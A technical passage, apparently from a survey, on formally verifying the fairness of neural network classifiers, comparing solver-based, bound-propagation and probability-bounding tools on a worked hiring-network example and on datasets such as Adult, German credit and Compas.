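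The Mahalanobis distance is also difficult to encode because it contains squares, which these programs can't express directly. A box drawn around the ellipse of permitted differences avoids the squares, but with n attributes its corners can be as far as ε√n from the centre, so the solver also compares some people who don't count as similar. Proofs of fairness remain valid, but the solver may fail to prove that a fair network is fair. For the same reason, a large gap doesn't prove a violation until someone has checked the distance between the two people and run both records through the network.

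Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units, allowing the solver 180 seconds per problem. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still a valid guarantee. They also report certificates for networks with up to thousands of neurons. The tested networks were unfair by this measure even though they had not received the main sensitive attributes. At ε = 0.25, the computed maximum gap was above 0.5 for every network, which is enough to put two similar people on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

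### CertiFair's paired network

CertiFair, a tool by Khedr and Shoukry, merges two copies of the network, as Kim and colleagues did to test α,β-CROWN. Each attribute has its own tolerance, as in the relaxed form of dependency fairness. The merged network outputs the absolute difference between the two decisions, which must be 0 for every similar pair. To check this, the verifier PeregriNN starts with a linear relaxation of each ReLU and refines it until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

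CertiFair runs a separate check for each combination of categorical values, such as occupation and marital status, and reports the percentage of combinations with no violations. Each combination counts equally, no matter how many people it describes. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. When similar people could differ only in the protected attribute, ordinarily trained networks passed for 2% of the combinations on Adult, 15% on German credit, 34% on a law school dataset and 47% on Compas.

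Khedr and Shoukry also compared this check with one that covers only inputs near people in the Adult data. With numerical attributes scaled to between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.03, they found no violations near those people, but only 66% of the combinations passed the full check. That share was 7% at a tolerance of 0.02 and 6% at 0.05. A wider tolerance can only add violations, so the three figures cannot all come from the same network.

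Tolerances share the drawback described earlier for the relaxed condition. If numerical attributes vary continuously, a combination passes only if the network makes the same decision about everyone in it.

### Requiring fairness only where the network is confident

One way around this is to exempt decisions close to the threshold. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) consider two people who differ in the protected attribute and are otherwise similar. They require that if the network's confidence in its decision about one of them is above κ, the other gets the same decision. Confidence is the probability the network assigns to the outcome it chooses.

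This exemption can hide every violation in the hiring network. If a sigmoid turns the network's scores into probabilities, a score of 0.56 or −0.56 corresponds to a confidence of 0.636. All scores in the six unfair pairs fall between those two values, so the network passes at κ = 0.64, even though it still rejects six men and hires their female counterparts. The test exempts applicants near the threshold, who are the most affected by a small bias.

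A developer can also manipulate the test. Dividing all the hiring scores by ten changes no decisions but lowers the highest confidence from 0.93 to 0.56. The network would then pass at κ = 0.6 because none of its decisions reaches that confidence. An auditor should therefore check how many decisions exceed the confidence threshold.

Athavale and colleagues implemented the check in Marabou, a general verifier, and replaced the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. They tested networks with up to 50 neurons.

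| Network | Protected attribute | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved fair | 10 s |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved fair | 11 s |
| Compas | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| Compas | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| Compas | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| Compas | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved fair | 171 min |

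The German credit results are the strongest because a network with two outcomes always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. But the network was only 71% accurate, about what it would achieve by approving everyone. The proof for Compas and ethnicity took nearly 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at a threshold of 0.99, and it covers only decisions about which the network is almost certain.

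In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the running times and sometimes needed minutes where the original study had reported less than a minute. They also point out that Athavale and colleagues did not check whether any input reached the lowest confidence level at which a network passed.

### Networks built from logic gates

Kresse and colleagues apply the confidence-based test to logic-gate networks, which are easier to verify. Each unit applies a logical operation chosen during training, such as AND or XOR, to two bits. Numbers are encoded as rows of bits, so three years of experience out of five could be 11100. Each possible outcome has its own block of output bits, and the network predicts the outcome whose block has the most 1s.

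Verifying such a network requires only a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false variables and no arithmetic. The gates involve no rounding, so the proof avoids the floating-point problems that affect ordinary networks. Kresse and colleagues tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. Within eight hours per network, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which each was fair, except for German credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. For each threshold, they also confirmed that some input reached it.

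The networks were about 83% accurate on Adult, compared with 77% for the network that Athavale and colleagues verified. A developer who is still choosing a design could therefore realistically use them, but they don't help an auditor who has to check an existing ReLU network.

### Searching one path at a time

PyFair, by Huang and colleagues, combines testing with SMT solving. It runs a pair of records through two copies of the network and tracks which units are active. It then uses the solver to find a pair that would produce a different activation pattern, runs that pair, and repeats until it finds a violation or no patterns remain. The hiring network has only three possible patterns, which are listed in the first table in this section.

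According to Huang and colleagues, a search that finds no violations counts as a proof only if the solver's conditions exactly describe the decision rule, the activation functions and the input domain, and the search covers every possible pattern. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive. Even a complete search doesn't account for rounding in the deployed system unless the conditions include it.

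PyFair's underlying testing tool, which changes one record at a time, found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, while Fairify found them in 19. But the tool took ten hours on one network, whereas Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network.

Proofs were much harder to obtain. Huang and colleagues took five German credit networks and set the weights on age to zero, which made the networks fair by construction because age could not affect any decision. With a 30-minute limit, PyFair proved two of them fair, each with about ten hidden units. One proof took 40 seconds, and the other finished two seconds before the limit. PyFair could not decide the other three, which had 50 to 124 hidden units.

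### Tracking the difference between the two copies

A verifier can avoid this waste by calculating how far apart the two copies can be at each unit, since in such networks the difference is always zero. In the hiring network, the man's sum is always 0.5 higher than the woman's in h₁ and 0.7 higher in h₂. ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge or reverse it. Because h₁ is always active, its difference is still 0.5 after ReLU, while the difference in h₂ is between 0 and 0.7. The man's score minus the woman's must then lie between 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and 0.1, which is the exact range.

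SABRE, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, combines such differences with branch and bound. When the limits are too loose, it picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases according to which copy's sum is higher. Most other tools split on whether a single unit is active. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, SABRE solved 67 problems that a method without splitting had left open, while two versions that split on single units solved 12 and 9. On one set of image classifiers, SABRE solved fewer than those two versions, 23 against 28 and 31.

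SABRE proves global robustness, meaning that inputs within a given distance of each other always get similar scores. Similarity-based individual fairness has the same form, but Fukuda and colleagues did not test SABRE on fairness problems. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing which copy's sum is higher does not always determine whether either unit is active.

### When to use a solver

For dependency fairness on a network with more than a few dozen hidden units, bounds are usually the better starting point, as FairQuant's results against Fairify suggest. Bounds can also show how much of the domain is fair, which a single counterexample can't. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) tries to overcome this limitation by using SMT and mixed-integer solvers to find a first violation and then measuring how far the discrimination extends.

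A solver is worth the extra time when the answer depends on exact conditions. It can require whole numbers, exactly one occupation per person, or an age at least 16 years above the years of experience, so that its counterexamples describe possible people. FairQuant's boxes can't express the age condition. A solver can also decide the case of the man who scores exactly 0, if its conditions state the hiring rule correctly.

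Solvers are most useful when similar people may differ in several attributes at once, which FairQuant does not allow. A mixed-integer program can compare an applicant with everyone within a weighted or Mahalanobis distance, or use a second neural network to measure similarity, as Benussi and colleagues do. This flexibility can be worth hours of computation when the network is small and the definition of similarity is carefully chosen.

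## Checking group fairness by bounding probabilities

Two records can prove that the hiring network violates dependency fairness, but a verifier can learn almost nothing from them about how often the network hires women and men. To check demographic parity, the verifier must determine which applicants the network hires and add up their probabilities. Bounds on the total can be enough. If the verifier can prove that the network hires at least 90% of women and at most 70% of men, the parity ratio is at most 0.78, so the network fails the 0.8 threshold.

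### Why counting is harder than searching

Anyone who finds an unfairly treated pair can convince others by showing them the pair. Problems whose positive answers have such short, easily checked evidence form the class NP. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the counting versions of these problems, which ask how many solutions exist. There is usually no short evidence that a count is correct. A list of the 22 men hired would be enough for the hiring network, but the corresponding list for a German credit network could contain trillions of records.

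Boetius and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Luca Marzari and others that computing the share of a domain on which a network violates a property is #P-complete. The problem is in #P, and a fast method for solving it could be used to solve every other problem in #P quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Verifying statements about probabilities is at least as difficult, or #P-hard, because it includes this problem as the special case of a single probability and equally likely inputs.

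The problem remains hard even for a simplified network. Once the state of every hidden unit is fixed, the hired applicants form a region with flat sides, and Albarghouthi and colleagues note that computing the volume of even one such region is #P-hard. The difficulty then comes from the number of attributes. But these results concern the worst case, and Boetius and colleagues point out that they do not determine which problems people can solve in practice.

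### Summing boxes with FairSquare

FairSquare, the tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, takes as input a program that makes hiring decisions and a population model, which is a program that generates random applicants. It combines them into a formula that is true for exactly those applicants who belong to a given group and get the job. The formula describes a region in the space of possible applicants, and the group's hiring rate is the probability of that region divided by the probability that an applicant belongs to the group.

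The probability of an irregular region is hard to compute. If the attributes vary independently, though, the probability of a box is just the product of the probabilities that each attribute falls within its range. FairSquare therefore uses an SMT solver to find boxes that lie entirely inside the region.

In the hiring network, a man gets the job if x₃ < 3.75(x₁ − 1). A box in which x₁ runs from l₁ to u₁ and x₃ from l₃ to u₃ lies inside this region if its least favourable corner does:

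u₃ < 3.75(l₁ − 1).

Suppose for now that all values in each attribute's range are equally likely. The solver might first choose the box of interview scores from 3 to 5 with any experience, which covers 50% of the men. The next box must not overlap the first, so it could cover interview scores from 2 to 3 with 0 to 3.7 years of experience, which adds 18.5%. The network therefore hires at least 68.5% of men. FairSquare finds an upper limit by searching for boxes of rejected men in the same way. A box of interview scores from 1 to 1.5 with 2 to 5 years of experience covers 7.5% of the men, so the network hires at most 92.5%. The true figure is 83.3%.

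The upper and lower bounds can get arbitrarily close to the true rate, even though no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a slanted edge. To get close in reasonable time, FairSquare needs boxes that contain many applicants. It approximates each attribute's distribution with a step function that has only a few steps, uses the solver to find boxes above a minimum size, and lowers the minimum when none are left. It also stretches each box as far as possible. Albarghouthi and colleagues found that FairSquare needed both techniques to perform adequately.

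Treating whole numbers as continuous can change the verdict. When interview scores and experience can take fractional values, the hiring network hires 99.0% of women and 83.3% of men, a parity ratio of 0.842, which passes the 0.8 threshold. For the 60 whole-number records, the ratio is 0.786, which fails. FairSquare can handle whole numbers only if the population model encodes them properly.

FairSquare's proofs are valid in exact arithmetic, and its bounds converge on the true ratio. It handles decision trees, linear classifiers and small ReLU networks. Albarghouthi and colleagues tested it on 39 problems about whether salary decisions were fair to women, using a threshold of 0.85 and a 15-minute limit for the main search. FairSquare proved 21 fair and 11 unfair. It left seven unresolved, including all three for the largest network, which had three inputs and two hidden units. For one of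 these, the bounds on the ratio were still 0.03 and 674.7 after 15 minutes.

The tests also included decision trees that did not use the applicant's sex. Several passed when all attributes were independent in the population model, but failed when the model included correlations from census data. If the population model contains such correlations, a group fairness verifier can detect discrimination through proxies, which a proof of dependency fairness does not rule out.

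### Turning rates into logical formulas

Another approach translates the decision-maker into a formula of true-or-false variables. The hiring rate is then the weighted share of assignments that make the formula true, which specialised solvers can compute.

Justicia, which Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel presented in 2021, uses stochastic satisfiability. As *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) explains, a stochastic satisfiability formula has existential variables, whose values the solver chooses, and randomised variables, which are true with given probabilities. The solver looks for the choice that makes the formula most likely to be true. In its general form, where the two kinds of variable can alternate, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

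To check fairness, the protected attributes are treated as existential variables and the other attributes as random. In the hiring network, the solver chooses the applicant's sex to maximise the probability of being hired. It picks "female", which gives a hiring probability of 28/30. A second query maximises the probability of rejection, and the solver picks "male", which gives a rejection probability of 8/30. The highest and lowest hiring rates are therefore 93.3% and 73.3%, which gives the parity ratio of 0.786.

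Bounding probabilities is a roundabout way to compare two groups defined by one protected attribute, but it is useful when an auditor wants to combine several attributes. For example, two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, and the solver can find the most and least favoured without a separate calculation for each. The auditor also doesn't need to decide beforehand which group is disadvantaged.

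Justicia works on decision trees and linear classifiers, not on ordinary ReLU networks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, discuss it alongside FairSquare and note that it has explicit error bounds. These limit the error from estimating the attributes' probabilities from a finite sample. The other verifiers in this section take those probabilities as given.

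The approach can also benefit from faster solvers. *DPER* (Phan and Vardi, 2022) presents one for formulas in which all the choices come before the random events, the form needed to compare groups. It competes with the best existing solvers when each variable interacts with only a few others. Small decision trees fit that condition better than neural networks, where every unit in a layer usually depends on every unit in the previous one.

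#### Binarised networks

NPAQ applies model counting, which counts the assignments that make a formula true, to binarised neural networks. In these networks, weights and hidden values can only be +1 or −1, so each unit checks whether enough of its inputs agree with its weights, a rule that translates directly into logic. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, presents an encoding that adds auxiliary variables but preserves the number of solutions.

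The property can involve the inputs and outputs of several networks, according to *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020). An auditor could therefore use two copies of a network to count the pairs that receive different decisions. For the hiring network, this count would be six out of 30, which a search for a single counterexample can't show.

NPAQ estimates each count to within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, with a chosen high probability. A parity ratio compares two counts, so the errors can compound. If ε is 0.1, the calculated ratio can be off by a factor of up to 1.21, so a true ratio of 0.786 could be calculated as anything from 0.65 to 0.95. To reliably distinguish it from 0.8, each count would have to be accurate to within about 0.45%. NPAQ is therefore better suited to finding large disparities than to settling cases near a legal threshold.

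### Branch and bound on probabilities

The method of Boetius and colleagues, called PV (for ProbabilisticVerification), keeps FairSquare's idea of summing boxes but replaces the SMT solver with bound propagation. It writes the parity ratio in terms of four probabilities:

ratio = (p₁ · p₄) / (p₂ · p₃),

where p₁ is the probability that an applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group and gets the job, p₂ the probability of belonging to that group, and p₃ and p₄ the same two probabilities for the advantaged group. For each of the four, PV starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 and repeats these steps:

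1. Select the unsettled boxes with the highest probability. At the start, there is only one box, which contains the whole domain.
2. Compute bounds for each selected box with CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds.
3. If everyone in a box satisfies the condition, such as being a man whom the network hires, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If nobody does, subtract it from the upper limit.
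4. Combine the limits for all four probabilities into limits on the ratio, and stop if both are on the same side of the threshold.
5. Otherwise, split the selected boxes that are still unsettled and continue.

PV chooses which attribute to split by trying each one with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, and picking the one that seems to improve the bounds most. It splits whole-number attributes between whole numbers. For a categorical attribute such as occupation, it separates one value, like "nurse", from all the others. If an attribute has no upper limit, PV splits at ever larger values until the probability of the remaining tail is negligible.

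PV can use any input distribution for which it can calculate the exact probability of a box. These distributions include Bayesian networks, which describe how attributes depend on one another. PV can also exclude impossible records by dividing the probability that a record is possible and the person is hired by the probability that a record is possible.

#### The hiring network

In the hiring example, men are the disadvantaged group, and all 60 records are equally likely. Earlier bounds showed that everyone with an interview score of 3 or more gets the job. These applicants make up 60% of each sex, so each hiring rate is between 0.6 and 1. The ratio of the men's hiring rate to the women's is lowest if the network hires 60% of men and all women, and highest if it hires all men and 60% of women, so it lies between 0.6/1 = 0.6 and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

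The table continues the calculation by hand, with each row adding to the applicants already settled.

| Applicants settled | Women's hiring rate | Men's hiring rate | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview scores of 3 to 5 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.67 |
| Scores of 2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.733 to 0.933 | 0.733 to 1.167 |
| Scores of 1 with 1–5 years of experience | 0.9 to 0.933 | 0.733 to 0.767 | 0.786 to 0.852 |
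| Scores of 1 with no experience | 0.933 | 0.733 | 0.786 |

Women and men can be split in different places. The six women with an interview score of 2 form a single box, because bound propagation gives them a lowest score of 0.40. The men with that interview score need a split between three and four years of experience. FairQuant had to split the women there too, because it had to settle both members of each pair together.

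The length of the calculation depends on the threshold. An auditor who required a ratio of 0.7 could stop after the second row, and one who required 0.9 could stop after the third. At 0.8, PV needs the last row, because the verdict depends on the man who scores exactly 0. Once PV proves that the network rejects him, the ratio is 0.786, which is below 0.8 and therefore proves a violation.

Boetius and colleagues treat a tie as a favourable decision, so PV, using their formula, would count this man as hired and prove that the network passes. Since this employer hires only applicants who score above 0, the auditor should bound the probability of rejection, meaning a score of 0 or below, and subtract it from 1.

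Whether a box is settled does not depend on the applicant distribution, so an employer with weaker applicants could assign new probabilities to the same boxes and get the ratio of 0.58 from the earlier table without more bound propagation. This would be useful when many employers share a network, as with some pymetrics models. PV would need a small change to allow this reuse, because it keeps only the running totals and discards the settled boxes.

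#### Why the result is sound

PV counts a box as hired only if the bounds prove that the network hires everyone in it. The boxes do not overlap, so their total probability can't exceed the true probability of being hired. Similarly, the total for the rejected boxes can't exceed the true probability of rejection, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper limit on the probability of being hired. The limits on the ratio are valid because they assume the least and most favourable combinations of the four probabilities. All these limits are correct at every stage, so an auditor can stop PV at any time.

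The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for rounding errors when it calculates probabilities, although they say that it could. With millions of small boxes, these errors could matter when the ratio is very close to the threshold.

#### When PV is guaranteed to finish

PV is complete if the ratio does not exactly equal the threshold and the probability that an applicant's score lies exactly on the decision boundary is zero.

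If the ratio were exactly 0.8, PV might bound it between 0.79 and 0.81, then between 0.799 and 0.801, and so on without ever reaching a verdict. The second condition matters when a network gives many applicants the same score. Suppose a fifth of applicants score exactly 0. As PV splits a box of these applicants, the bounds on their scores may shrink towards 0 but still include slightly negative values, so PV never counts the box as hired.

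Without ties, everyone whose score is above or below 0 eventually falls into a box small enough for the bounds to settle. The probability of the unsettled boxes then shrinks to zero, and the limits on the ratio converge. Boetius and colleagues consider the conditions only mildly restrictive, because an auditor can shift either threshold slightly. The conditions are unnecessary for a finite domain such as the hiring example, because repeated splitting reduces every box to a single record whose score is known exactly.

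The completeness proof also requires PV to keep splitting every attribute, which the splitting rule Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments does not guarantee. A variant that regularly splits the widest attribute does guarantee this, and it performed about as well. The experimental results are sound with either rule, but the guarantee of a verdict applies only to the variant.

### How PV performed

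Boetius and colleagues ran PV on FairSquare's neural network problems, which involve only tiny networks, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. On the problems that both tools solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657. PV also solved four problems that FairSquare could not finish within 15 minutes.

Boetius and colleagues created MiniACSIncome, the census benchmark from the first section, to find PV's limits. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to verify demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest version uses sex alone, and each larger version adds an attribute, such as age, education or weekly working hours. The input distribution is a Bayesian network fitted to the census data.

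With ten hidden units, PV solved the versions with up to seven attributes in less than 30 minutes each. It exceeded the one-hour limit on the version with eight, which has 2.4 billion possible records. A program that listed every record at a rate of a million per second would finish in 40 minutes. PV's advantage is clearer when attributes are continuous or the domain is much larger, provided the bounds can settle large boxes.

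Network size mattered much less. On the version with four attributes, PV's running time hardly changed for networks with up to 10,000 units in one layer or ten layers of ten units. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been as simple as those of the small ones. Verification could be much harder for a task that needs a large network.

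#### How tight the limits have to be

PV's method for bounding a single probability makes slower progress the longer it runs. Boetius and colleagues also tested it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, bounding the share of inputs that violate a safety rule. For one network, the lower and upper bounds were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, 0.61% and 2.26% after a minute, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The last 59 minutes reduced the gap by a factor of only 2.6. Another tool found the exact answer, 1.43%, but took almost nine hours on more powerful hardware.

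Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on how common the favourable decision is. Suppose a verifier computes each of two groups' hiring rates to within 0.3 percentage points. If both rates are about 50%, the parity ratio lies between 0.99 and 1.01, and the network easily passes the 0.8 threshold. If both are about 2%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.35, so the verifier cannot determine whether the network passes. Selective jobs and scholarships therefore need much tighter bounds than decisions that favour half the applicants.

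### Newer methods

Boxes fit slanted decision boundaries poorly, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids boxes by splitting on hidden units, as Neurify does.

Boetius and colleagues had called this kind of splitting promising but warned that measuring the resulting regions takes a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras proved their method sound and complete for ReLU networks if it can calculate these probabilities exactly. In practice, the method estimates them by random sampling, so its guarantee is weaker than PV's, though its confidence is above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

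The comparison used problems from the 2025 verification competition, with a limit of two minutes per problem. The task was to decide whether an output stays correct with at least 95% probability when random noise affects the input. The table gives the share of problems each method solved on some of the benchmarks. For BaB-prob, it shows the result of the better of its two versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
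|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| Language | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV remains competitive with up to five inputs, and BaB-prob is far better with 30 or more. The fairness datasets in earlier sections have 6 to 20 inputs, so the results do not show which method would suit them best. These tests also cover only a small area around one input, while fairness problems cover the whole population. More hidden units can then switch between active and inactive, which would give BaB-prob more cases to consider.

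Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, keep the boxes but choose them more carefully. They run sample inputs through the network and concentrate on those close to the decision boundary. They then use these samples in a regression tree, which divides data by a series of yes-or-no questions, to suggest where to split. CROWN still has to prove that each box is settled, so an unrepresentative sample can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

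On nine collision avoidance networks, the new method took 47 to 386 seconds, while basic branch and bound exceeded two hours on every one. The comparison probably understates PV's performance, because the basic version always split the widest attribute instead of using PV's preferred rule. The new method struggled on some problems with nine inputs, and in the worst case 65% of the probability was still unsettled when it stopped.

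Li and colleagues assume that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which is reasonable for sensor noise but not for categories such as sex or occupation. Their method would need a different way to calculate probabilities before it could verify a hiring network. NNV3, a general-purpose tool, can certify individual fairness, but Tumlin and colleagues list group fairness as future work.

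## Acting on the result: undecided regions, size limits and repair

Verification of a realistic network usually proves part of the domain fair, produces a list of counterexamples and leaves some regions undecided. The developer then has to decide whether to use the network, verify it further or repair it.

### Reading the verdict

A certified share of 80% means that the network treats at least 80% of possible records fairly. The share of real applicants treated fairly can be lower, because applicants are not spread evenly over the domain. In the hiring network, all six unfair pairs have interview scores of 1 or 2. If only their sex were different, 93% of applicants in the strongest pool considered earlier would get the same decision, compared with 63% in the weakest pool.

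Real datasets show similar gaps. Ma and colleagues measured how often existing networks treated people unfairly, both among the people in each dataset and among 100,000 records drawn at random from the domain.

| Dataset and protected attribute | People in the dataset | Random records |
|---|---|---|
| Compas, age | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Adult, age | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| German credit, gender | 2.6% | 7.4% |
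| Bank, age | 1.1% | 6.7% |

A verifier that weights all records equally could certify at most about 89% of the Compas domain. A reader could not tell from that figure that a different age would change the prediction for nearly half of the people in the data.

A counterexample shows that a violation exists, but not how common violations are. To estimate that, an auditor can draw a random sample of applicants, change each applicant's protected attribute and count how many decisions change.

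Sampling also helps with undecided regions, which may be entirely fair. After FairQuant's second split of the hiring domain, 12 pairs were still undecided, but the network treats both members of six of those pairs equally. Suppose a verifier proves 90% of a domain fair, and 3,000 random pairs from the remaining 10% show no violation. At 95% confidence, violations make up less than 0.01% of the whole domain.

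### Working on undecided regions

The simplest way to handle undecided regions is to keep splitting them. This works well when few are left and the attributes are whole numbers, because the regions eventually shrink to single records. However, each extra round can double the number of regions, so raising FairQuant's limit from 20 splits to 30 could multiply the work by about 1,000.

Tighter bounds can settle a region without splitting it, as symbolic bounds did for interview scores of 4 and 5 in the hiring network. A method called α-CROWN tightens the bounds further by adjusting the slope of the lower line for each relaxed unit until the bounds are as tight as possible. Storing these slopes can take far more memory than storing the network. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tested a network whose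 weights took up 1.5 MB, while the slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 regions at a time.

Narrowing the domain takes little computation, but the proof then covers fewer people. If the proof covers only interview scores of 3 or more, an employer who relies on it needs software that stops the network from deciding about anyone with a lower score. Removing impossible records from the domain does not exclude any real people.

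The developer can also train a smaller or simpler network, but this may reduce accuracy, and the new network must be verified from scratch. Retraining is usually worth trying only when undecided regions cover much of the domain and the other options have failed.

### Isolated and systematic violations

A verifier may find thousands of counterexamples, and a developer needs to know which ones to deal with first. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* ranks them by how strongly the protected attributes affect the score. Its tool, HyFair, takes one person's record and tries every possible value of the protected attributes. It sorts the resulting scores into 20 bands, each five percentage points wide, and counts the bands that contain at least one score, a number called k. If k is 1, the protected attributes make little difference to that person's score, whereas if k is 18, the person could receive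 almost any score depending on those attributes.

HyFair first uses a mixed-integer solver to find a violation, then runs a four-hour random search for records with a higher k. Finally, it generates 5,000 records similar to the worst cases and fits a decision tree that describes where k is high. For one Adult network, AC2, a branch of the tree covered unmarried people with certain types of employer and countries of origin who worked at most 64 hours a week and had capital gains of at most $11,000. A rule like this points to a systematic problem, whereas a violation is more likely to be isolated if k is high for one record but low for its neighbours.

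The highest k was between 16 and 20 on the Adult networks and between 6 and 9 on the Bank networks. With a decision threshold of 50%, only ten bands lie on each side, so any k above 10 means the protected attributes can change the decision. A lower k may reflect differences in score that leave the decision unchanged. On AC2, the search found an average of 2,245 violations per run, but only about four reached the maximum of 19.

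The measure is less useful for an attribute with two values, because k is then at most 2. It cannot rank the six violations in the hiring network. A description of the unfair region, like the one Libra produces, would help more there.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to refuse to score anyone who matched the decision tree's description. On the Adult network AC12, this reduced the share of search attempts that found a violation from 70.8% to 0.3%, but on AC1 the share rose from 53.3% to 68.6%. Someone also has to decide about the people the network refuses to score. The second remedy was to retrain the networks on the violations, which reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Retraining often increased the highest k, and on AC8 it raised the share of attempts that found a violation from 57% to 81%. A developer should therefore verify a network again after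 either change.

The study also shows why a certificate may need a second check. It excluded two Bank networks, BM4 and BM7, from the search because its solver had certified them as fair. But Fairify found violations in both during the same study, and FairQuant had found counterexamples in every Bank network. The solver may have reached its 100-second time limit.

### What limits the size of a network

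The number of hidden units is a poor predictor of whether verification will succeed. FairQuant fully resolved a network with 10,000 hidden units but only six inputs. Each additional input multiplies the regions a verifier may have to examine. Halving each of 20 attributes once produces about a million regions. PV, the group fairness verifier, exceeded its one-hour limit at eight inputs on a network with only ten hidden units.

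Depth also matters because it loosens the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 256 units per layer, by replacing the tighter bounds in some middle layers with interval arithmetic. The final bounds hardly moved with two layers, but moved by up to 5.6 with four and up to 792 with six. They were still correct, but bounds that wide are rarely tight enough to prove anything with.

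The complexity of the decision boundary may matter most. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) ran Fairify on untrained networks with weights close to zero. Fairify proved all 16,000 parts of the Adult domain fair in 38 minutes. On AC7, a trained network for the same task, it spent 178 minutes on 21 parts, finding violations in 15 and leaving six undecided. The untrained Adult network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone, so it probably had almost no decision boundary for Fairify to examine.

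General-purpose verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check local robustness instead of fairness across a population. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used α,β-CROWN to prove a property of an image classifier with roughly 24 million weights (about 95 MB).

Memory is the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. But this saved almost no memory once α,β-CROWN had to use branch and bound, because the slopes then took up nearly all of it.

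Large language models are far beyond this range. They are transformers, and the transformer in the same study had only 75,000 weights. α,β-CROWN completed ten rounds of branch and bound on it, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin report no verdict. A language model with a billion weights, small by current standards, is about 40 times the size of the image classifier and 13,000 times the size of that transformer.

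Language models are hard to verify not only because of their size but also because they take free text as input, which has no separate field for sex and no fixed list of attributes with lower and upper limits. Even defining the input domain is therefore hard, and researchers have turned to statistical certificates for these models.

### Repairing a network with ProF

ProF, the method by Ma and colleagues, changes an existing network so that it provably treats chosen people fairly. The developer selects a set of records, and for each one ProF considers everyone who counts as similar, such as people who differ only in sex.

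The first step concerns the features, meaning the values in the last hidden layer. ProF computes bounds on the features over each group of similar people and trains the network to narrow them. The training minimises the average of

(current total width of the bounds) / (original total width)

plus the usual prediction error on a small set of training data. If the width reached zero, everyone in the group would have the same features and therefore get the same decision. Training rarely gets that far, so this step alone gives no guarantee.

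The second step changes the weights w and the bias b of the last layer. A mixed-integer program looks for the smallest total change,

minimise Σⱼ |Δwⱼ| + |Δb|,

such that for each group of similar people, either the lower limit on the score is at least 0 or the upper limit is below 0. The program has one yes-or-no variable per group, which determines whether the whole group gets the favourable decision. With 100 groups there are 100 such variables, however large the network is.

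The limits on the score contain products of two unknowns, the weight changes and the features, and a linear program can't express such products. ProF uses linear programming duality to replace the search for the worst-case features with an equivalent problem that is linear in all its unknowns.

#### A repair in the hiring network

The woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience has features h₁ = 5.6 and h₂ = 1.0, and the man with the same score and experience has h₁ = 6.1 and h₂ = 1.7. The first step is meant to bring these values closer together, for example by shrinking the weights on sex. Halving both weights, to 0.25 and 0.35, would reduce the number of violations in the whole network from six to two.

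Suppose ProF skipped this step and changed only the last layer. Hiring both applicants would require raising the weight on h₁ from 0.2 to about 0.279. Rejecting both takes a smaller change, to about 0.178, so that is the program's solution. It removes the violation by rejecting the woman, whom the original network hired. The new weight also makes the network reject men with an interview score of 2 and three years of experience, while it still hires their female counterparts. The network still has six violations because the guarantee covers only the pair that the developer chose to repair.

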